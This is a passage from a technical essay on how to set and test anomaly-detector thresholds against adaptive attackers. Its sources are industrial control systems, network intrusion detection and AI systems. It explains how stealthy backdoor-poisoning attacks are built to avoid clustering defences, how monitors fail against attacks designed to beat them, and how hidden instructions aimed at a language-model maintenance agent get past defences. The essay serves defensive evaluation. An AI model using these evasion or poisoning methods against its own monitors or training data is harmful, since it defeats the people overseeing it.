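except at the ends of the range. Moving up from rᵢ₋₁ to rᵢ gains the attacker rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁, but it also raises the chance of getting caught by this probability, at an expected cost of the same amount. The attacker therefore has no reason to prefer one reward in the range to another. In one of their examples, rewards rise in steps of 1 and the penalty is 120, so each threshold inside the range has a probability of 1/120. The attacker, in turn, copies the relative frequencies of normal behaviour within that range, which leaves the defender equally unable to gain by favouring one threshold.

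Dritsoula and colleagues also show why a new feature can perform better in tuning than in use. In a small numerical example, the defender at first counts only visits to a valuable server, then also measures how often a visitor's connections to other machines fail. The defender's payoff rises sharply while the attacker doesn't know about the second feature, but most of the gain disappears once the attacker responds to it.

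### Attackers who can retry

Randomising works in these games because the attacker gets only one attempt. It can do worse than a fixed threshold if the defender draws a new threshold for every attempt, failed attempts carry no penalty, and the attacker needs only one success. In the worked example, the attacker then keeps sending the attack that scores just under 5 until it passes. This takes two attempts on average, and the chance of ten failures in a row is below 0.1%. The damage is then 250 and the total loss 294, compared with 200 for the best fixed threshold, against which retrying a blocked attack never helps.

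A penalty for each failure can restore the benefit. The persistent attacker fails once on average before succeeding, so if each failure reduces the attacker's gain by x, persistence gains 250 − x on average. The safe attack gains 125, so it is the better choice only when x exceeds 125. Whether x is that large depends, as with the alarm budget, on how hard accounts are to replace.

If the defender draws the threshold once and keeps it, the attacker can find it by probing. The damage would then be 125 or 250 with equal chance, and the average loss would be 232. In general, randomising can't beat the best fixed threshold if the attacker learns the drawn threshold before attacking, because an average of several losses is never lower than the smallest.

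### Damage against time between false alarms

Many operators would struggle to say how many false alarms are as bad as one overflowing tank. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues avoid this comparison in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They assume an attacker who knows the detector and always stays below its threshold. The detector then catches no attacks at any threshold, which makes a ROC curve useless, so they plot a different curve.

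For each threshold, an evaluator calculates how far an undetected attacker can push a quantity such as a water level per unit of time. The evaluator also runs the detector on attack-free data and divides the length of the recording by the number of false alarms to get the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same expected time between false alarms.

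In the worked example, if one normal input arrives per minute, a threshold of t produces a false alarm every e^t minutes on average. The greatest undetected damage is therefore 50 ln T, where T is the average time between false alarms in minutes. This maximum is about 150 when false alarms occur every 20 minutes and 300 when they occur every 403 minutes. Each doubling of T adds about 35. An operator can set T according to how often staff can deal with a false alarm, then use the formula to find how much undetected damage is still possible.

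Urbina and colleagues used this curve to compare detectors with and without memory. A detector without memory compares each measurement with a forecast and raises an alarm if the error exceeds t. An attacker can falsify every measurement by just under t, which adds up to nt over n steps. A detector with memory keeps a running total S, updated at each step by

S ← max(0, S + |error| − a),

and raises an alarm when S passes h. The allowance a is a little larger than the average normal error, so that S stays near zero in normal operation. The attacker can use up h once, but after that can add only a per step, for a total of h + na.

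Suppose normal errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A detector without memory, set at t = 4, gives a false alarm about every 16,000 steps and lets the attacker accumulate 400 units in 100 steps. A detector with memory, set at a = 1 and h = 10, gives fewer false alarms and limits the attacker to 110 units over the same 100 steps. Memory helps because t has to exceed almost every normal error, while a only has to exceed the average one.

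The comparison came out the same way in three settings:

- **A water-treatment testbed.** The attacker understated the level in a tank to make it overflow. Without memory, the detector could prevent a spill only at very low thresholds, with many false alarms. With memory, it could do so with a false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it rests on about three false alarms.
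- **Recordings from a large US water utility.** The detector with memory again allowed smaller false readings for the same time between false alarms. It did better still when its forecasts for one signal also used a closely correlated signal, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.
- **A simulated power grid.** The attacker manipulated equipment to shift the grid's frequency. Memory helped with both forecasting models tested, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every 0.04 minutes, or 2.4 seconds. This exception is what the formulas predict, since a detector without memory allows less per step when t is smaller than a.

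Better forecasts help as well, because smaller normal errors permit a lower threshold. In an attack on the testbed's acidity control, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 when the detector used the most detailed model, and less than three minutes when it used either of two simpler models. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can send false readings that match the forecasts perfectly while driving the plant into any state they choose, so no threshold limits the damage.

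### Objections to planning for a best response

Defenders rarely know what an attack is worth to the attacker, but they can choose a fixed threshold without knowing this if they assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. In the worked example, a threshold of 3.0 limits the loss to at most 200 whatever the attacker wants, provided the damage estimate is right. Defenders who use Urbina and colleagues' curve also don't need to estimate the cost of false alarms. Deterrence is riskier because it depends on the attacker's costs. If mounting the attack costs 75 instead of 125, a threshold of 2.5 no longer deters the attacker, and the loss is 207, slightly more than at 3.0.

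Real systems also face several attackers at once, and not all of them respond. Lisý and colleagues give every responding attacker the same costs, and Dritsoula and colleagues say their game would change significantly with more than one type of strategic attacker. A single fixed threshold is easier to adjust for such a mix. If half of the attackers respond while the others keep scoring 6 and get caught, the expected damage halves, and the best threshold rises from 3.0 to 3.7. If only a tenth respond, the best threshold is 5.3, with a loss of 31. The loss is then 32 with the threshold just below 6 and 65 with the threshold at 3.0.

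Tuning on past attacks is therefore nearly right while adaptive attackers are rare. But recorded attacks don't show what proportion of future attackers will adapt, and that proportion can rise quickly once someone shares a working method.

The calculation is still useful if the attacker doesn't optimise, because such an attacker does no more damage than the best response would. Dritsoula and colleagues' randomised strategy likewise guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff in their game, even against an automated script that ignores the detector. However, a defender who recognised the script might do better by targeting it directly.

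Ghafouri and colleagues also tested thresholds against accidental contamination, such as from a burst pipe, which can happen at any time of day. Thresholds tuned only for attacks did almost as well as possible against an equal mixture of attacks and accidents, but thresholds tuned for the mixture did much worse against attacks alone. An accident at a quiet hour does little harm even if the detector is slow, whereas an attacker will find any busy hour when the schedule makes the detector slow.

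False alarms burden ordinary users. Moving the threshold from 6 to 3.0 raises the false-positive rate from 0.25% to 5%, a twentyfold increase, and at realistic base rates nearly all alarms would be false. Randomising the threshold can produce even more false alarms. In one of Lisý and colleagues' solutions, the defender spends 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags almost 80% of normal events, which would by itself flag nearly 11% of all normal events. Randomising also means that two users who behave identically may be treated differently.

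The calculation is fair only if it counts the full loss from false alarms. If 1000e^(−t) covers the analysts' time but not the users', and counting both would double it, the best threshold is 3.7 and the false-positive rate is 2.5%. The defender can also limit the false-positive rate first and then choose the best threshold within that limit. With the original 1000e^(−t), a limit of 1% raises the threshold to 4.6 and the daily loss from 200 to 240, but spares users four fifths of the false alarms.

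## Testing the tuned detector with attacks designed against it

A defender can calculate the attacker's best response only with a formula for how each attack scores and what it gains. Most detectors built on neural networks have no usable formula of this kind, so the defender has to find the best response by experiment, by letting someone try to beat the finished detector. The test has six steps:

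1. Freeze every setting, including the features, the cluster count, the threshold and whatever happens after an alarm.
2. Write down what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and how many attempts are allowed.
3. Give the frozen detector to a separate team, or to an automated search, whose only goal is to beat it.
4. Confirm that each attack that gets through still does harm.
5. Report the miss rate at the threshold that will be used in practice.
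6. If the results lead to any change in the settings, repeat the test with attacks that played no part in the change.

In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) follow much of this procedure. Their main detector cross-checks 17 sensor channels on a hydraulic test rig, while other models use the same data to judge the condition of parts such as the cooler. They fixed the threshold, the channels under attack and the size of the allowed changes before using the test data. Their attacker can rescale and shift the readings of the chosen channels but can't change the other channels, the models or the threshold.

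They count an attack as successful only if it turns a correct judgement into a falsely reassuring one without raising an alarm. Counting alarms alone would have misled them, because attacks aimed at a particular judgement raised alarms more often than attacks that only tried to stay hidden (49.2% of cases versus 36.5%), yet caused more than twice as many falsely reassuring errors.

Limiting the attacker's knowledge reduced the harm less than a defender might hope. Attackers with full access to the models caused a median harm of 0.155 on a standardised scale. Those who had to train their own copies, using the same kind of model, caused between 0.058 and 0.156. It is therefore worth testing against both an attacker with full knowledge and one with the knowledge a real attacker would probably have.

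The miss rate should count original attacks rather than versions of them, because an attacker needs only one version to work. Suppose a search tries 200 versions of each of 50 attacks, and 100 harmful versions get through, spread over 20 of the attacks. The miss rate is then 40%, even though only 1% of the versions got through.

### Why detectors pass fixed tests and fail adaptive ones

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and defeated all of them. Many of the original tests had used attacks aimed only at the classifier. Carlini and Wagner optimised their attacks to fool both the classifier and the detector. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, even though their designers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so testing a defence with a standard adaptive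 attack isn't enough.

The same thing has since happened with language models. A 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, cited in *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), tested eight published defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defence.

A detector can do well on random attacks and still miss an attack designed against it. Suppose two sensors normally agree, and the anomaly score is the difference between their readings. A random change to either reading raises the score. But if the attacker raises both readings by the same amount, the score stays at zero while the average, which the plant uses to make decisions, can move as far as the attacker likes.

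Chebolu and colleagues found such blind spots in their sensor detector. It flagged 82.8% of random changes to single channels, with a false-positive rate of 3.18%. They then examined sets of one to four channels, each paired with a judgement an attacker might want to change. In 64.7% of these pairs, some small harmful change left the detector's measurements unchanged to a first approximation. The detector may still notice larger changes, so 64.7% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed. When they searched 680 held-out cases for complete attacks, they found attacks in 94 of them, or about 14%.

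They also use the calculation to decide which cases to search first. Searching the ten cases it ranked most vulnerable found a median of four successful attacks, compared with zero for ten cases picked at random. Simply ranking cases by how strongly the channels affect the judgement did about as well.

### Backdoors designed not to form a cluster

Activation clustering and similar defences rely on planted images forming their own group in a network's activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two attacks to prevent this. The attacker controls only a small part of the training data, but leaves the correct labels on some of the images that carry the trigger. The network then has to combine the trigger with what the image shows, which brings the planted images closer to genuine ones. The attacks also vary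 the trigger, so the planted images resemble each other less.

The table shows the share of planted images that four defences removed from a standard set of small photographs. The averages cover six earlier attacks.

| Defence | Earlier attacks, range | Earlier attacks, average | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8–98.0% | 76.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
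| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 32.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 99.4% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE is the most striking case because it had removed nearly all the planted images in the earlier attacks. After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the model was retrained, those attacks worked at most 7.7% of the time, while the two adaptive attacks worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. The silhouette score between planted and genuine images was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the earlier attacks, and about 0.11 and 0.09 for the adaptive ones.

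Adding correctly labelled trigger images helps hide the planted images but weakens the attack. Without any correctly labelled trigger images, the blended attack worked 89.0% of the time before any defence, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the planted images. With 150 correctly labelled trigger images, the attack worked 76.5% of the time, and with 450 it worked only 56.5% of the time. Planting too many images also makes them easier to detect again.

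These defences are weak because they rely on a difference appearing on its own, and the attacker can influence whether it does. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose creating the difference deliberately. They train a network on the suspect data together with a small set of randomly labelled clean images. The random labels stop the network from learning ordinary features but not the trigger, so the images whose labels it still predicts correctly are suspect. They report better results than 14 existing defences. However, the method needs clean data, and a defender would also have to test it against attacks designed to defeat it.

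### Learned detectors and a physics-based check

Arunkumar and colleagues compare several defences for a system that predicts how many operating cycles an engine has left. A language-model agent uses the predictions to schedule maintenance. The attacker makes small changes to the sensor readings so that a healthy engine seems to need immediate maintenance.

Their own check, the physics clock, uses the fact that remaining life can't increase and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. It carries up to 30 recently accepted predictions forward to the present and takes their median. It raises an alarm if the new prediction is too far from what that history allows.

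The first test used a fixed attack, which adds the same pattern to every set of readings. The second used an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it, staying below its threshold if it has one. The last two columns show how often a healthy engine would be sent for immediate maintenance without an alarm.

| Defence | False-positive rate | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
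|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the prediction is too uncertain | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Predictor trained on attacks | No alarms | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics clock | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far readings lie from their normal average, adjusted for how much they usually vary. In the fixed test it missed no attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the clock, so anyone choosing by that test would have picked it, but the adaptive attacker evaded it about half the time.

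Arunkumar and colleagues claim that the clock is the only defence of the four "whose evasion margin can be stated in advance". Suppose the normal prediction is m cycles above the lowest value the history allows, and the clock tolerates a further τ cycles. An attack that raises no alarm can then lower the prediction by at most m + τ cycles, a limit the defender can calculate before any attack.

The claim is correct for the clock when its history is clean, but a limit known in advance isn't necessarily useful. Before developing the clock, Arunkumar and colleagues tried a fixed range of physically possible values. The defender can calculate this range's limit too, yet an attacker could get past it in 52.9% of healthy cases.

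Such a limit doesn't require physics either. If the predictor were linear and the Mahalanobis detector accepted only distances up to T, no accepted input could move the prediction more than T standard deviations from its normal average. For the neural network used here, the defender would need a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the resulting limit on the prediction might be too loose to help. Chebolu and colleagues also mention certified defences, which limit how far bounded changes to an input can move a classifier's output. The clock has the advantage that its threshold applies directly to the quantity that drives the decision, much as Urbina and colleagues' damage measure does.

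The 4.6% also holds only if the attacker gets just one attempt against a clean history. Since accepted predictions become part of the history, a patient attacker can lower them gradually. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that this takes at least four steps for an engine at the maximum predicted life. Against such an attacker, the clock failed in 63.8% of healthy cases, more than the Mahalanobis detector's 50.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the patient attacker is idealised and the cases differ, but it means that the clock's large lead in the table may not hold in a longer attack.

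Comparing new predictions with a history updated only at inspections reduced the failure rate to 48.0% when inspections took place every 25 cycles. With inspections every 50 cycles, the failure rate was 65.5%, slightly worse than with no inspections, because the old history no longer matched the engine's condition.

The experiments also show why a test must cover the whole system. Another check makes the agent's maintenance decision follow a fixed rule based on the prediction. It blocked all the hidden instructions meant to change this decision, but it raised the success rate of the fixed sensor attack from 54% to 88%. Without the check, the agent sometimes ordered a harmless inspection, but the check made it act on the false prediction. A separate attack designed to cause alarms sent 96.1% of decisions to human staff, and the system has no defence against it.

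### How published tests choose attacks and settings

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), but this figure doesn't measure how thoroughly they did so. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021.

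Most of the papers chose their settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in new situations. Abad and colleagues therefore ran 15 defences with the default settings in each defence's published code. One was Meta-Sift, the method for finding clean data in a poisoned dataset. On one large image dataset, it nearly eliminated the backdoors while keeping about 71% accuracy. On a smaller dataset, accuracy was about 13% even without an attack. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. But a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect has little to tune on.

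They recommend giving every defence in a comparison the same tuning effort. The attacks need comparable tuning, because a carefully tuned detector tested against an untuned attack will look stronger than it is.

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, illustrate the problem. They started with an attack that changes the timing of network packets to get past an existing detector, then added two detectors that look for unusual timing. The new detectors caught 99.7% and 98.6% of the altered traffic, with almost no false alarms. But they knew which feature the attack changed and assumed the attacker didn't know about the new detectors. They also chose the attack's strength by its effect on the existing detector.

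The 99.7% result has another problem. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as real packets, rounding the times largely removed its ability to deceive the original detector. The first new detector was tested only on the version in memory, so it may have caught attacks that wouldn't work on a real network. The second was tested on the saved traffic. Some detection rates were also far below the averages, with the first new detector catching only 28% of one kind of attack and 24% of another on one smart bulb.

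Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepChronos*, also exclude adaptive attackers, but this weakens their main claim less than it weakens Bunzel and Siwakoti's. Bunzel and Siwakoti present their detector specifically as a defence against evasion, whereas Burkow and colleagues present theirs as a way to recognise ordinary intrusions with several stages. It combines a neural network with rules about the order in which those stages normally occur. Burkow and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could change their behaviour and explain that a proper test would have to preserve both the attack's purpose and the constraints of a real network. Until someone runs that test, their results apply only to attackers who don't adapt.

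### Misplaced threshold or lost separation

When an adaptive attack gets through, the defender needs to know whether the threshold is in the wrong place or the score no longer separates attacks from normal inputs, because retuning can fix only the threshold.

The search should therefore continue after an attack passes the threshold. For each attack a, the useful quantity is

u(a) = min s(a′) over all a′ in V(a),

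where V(a) is again the set of versions that still do what the attacker wants. This is the lowest score the attack can reach without losing its effect, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The defender then compares these lowest scores with the scores of normal inputs.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lowest attack scores follow one with standard deviation 0.5. Two detectors with different average lowest scores give these results:

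| Average lowest attack score | Miss rate at 0.1% false positives | Miss rate at 1% false positives | False-positive rate needed to miss only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 57% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 56% |

A lower threshold fixes the detector in the top row if the defender can tolerate 1% false positives. The other detector needs a new score, new features or a trusted reference that the attacker can't change. If the search had stopped as soon as each attack passed, the attacks on both detectors would have scored just below the threshold, and lowering it slightly would have appeared to fix both.

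In Guo and colleagues' experiment, activation clustering separated the planted images from the genuine ones almost perfectly but caught none of them, so the threshold was clearly misplaced. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the problem with Spectral Signature seems instead to be that its scores no longer separated the two groups well. It removed 4.5% of genuine images but only 13.3% and 10.0% of those planted in the two adaptive attacks, which is only two or three times as good as random removal. The activations of planted and genuine images still differed somewhat, because a classifier trained on labeled examples of both could partly separate them. A defender might therefore catch more planted images with a different score.

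Arunkumar and colleagues found that retuning can help only a little. When they tightened the threshold for a version of the clock that used five past predictions, the false-positive rate rose from 3.0% to 16.5%, but the patient attacker's success rate fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%.

### Choosing settings by the worst case

After testing several settings, the defender still has to choose one. The invented miss rates below are for three cluster counts against attackers who don't adapt, attackers who see only alarms, and attackers who know everything about the detector. Each cluster count has its threshold set for 1% false positives.

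| Cluster count | Recorded attacks | Attacker sees alarms | Attacker knows everything | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| 12 | 2% | 35% | 80% | 39% | 80% |

A defender who looked only at recorded attacks would choose 12 clusters. The average result is best with 5 clusters, and the worst case is best with 2. The average depends on how common each kind of attacker is. If the first two kinds are equally common, 5 clusters give a better average than 2 unless attackers who know everything make up more than about 47% of all attackers.

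The worst case is the better guide when one successful attack could be disastrous or when attackers can easily share what they learn. An average weighted by damage makes more sense if most attackers are unsophisticated and each successful attack does limited harm. A detector with 2 clusters would miss four times as many recorded attacks as one with 5.

The defender has to repeat the search for attacks at each detector setting, because the attacker's best response changes with the setting. With 50 attacks, a measured miss rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 55%. The defender should test the final setting on attacks that weren't used to choose it, as in nested validation.

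### A checklist and the limits of a failed attack

Before relying on an adaptive test, the defender should check that:

- the tested version, including its threshold and response to alarms, is the one in use;
- the report states the attacker's knowledge, access, number of attempts and ability to return later;
- the people or program running the search had an incentive to succeed and as much tuning effort as the detector;
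- the search can beat a deliberately weakened version of the detector;
- every counted attack still does harm after conversion into real traffic, sensor readings or other usable inputs;
- the results give miss rates and false-positive rates at the actual threshold, separately for each kind of attack;
- the test includes attempts to overwhelm operators with alarms;
- fresh attacks confirm any change to the settings.

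When the detector monitors an AI system, the defender can publish the miss rates and the assumptions about the attacker while restricting access to the attacks that worked.

A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the search for it was poor. Repeating the same search can show only that this method rarely works, and another might succeed every time. Calculating the strongest possible attack avoids this problem, as Arunkumar and colleagues did for a single attack on the clock. But the result holds only under its assumptions, and the clock did far worse when the attacker could keep trying.
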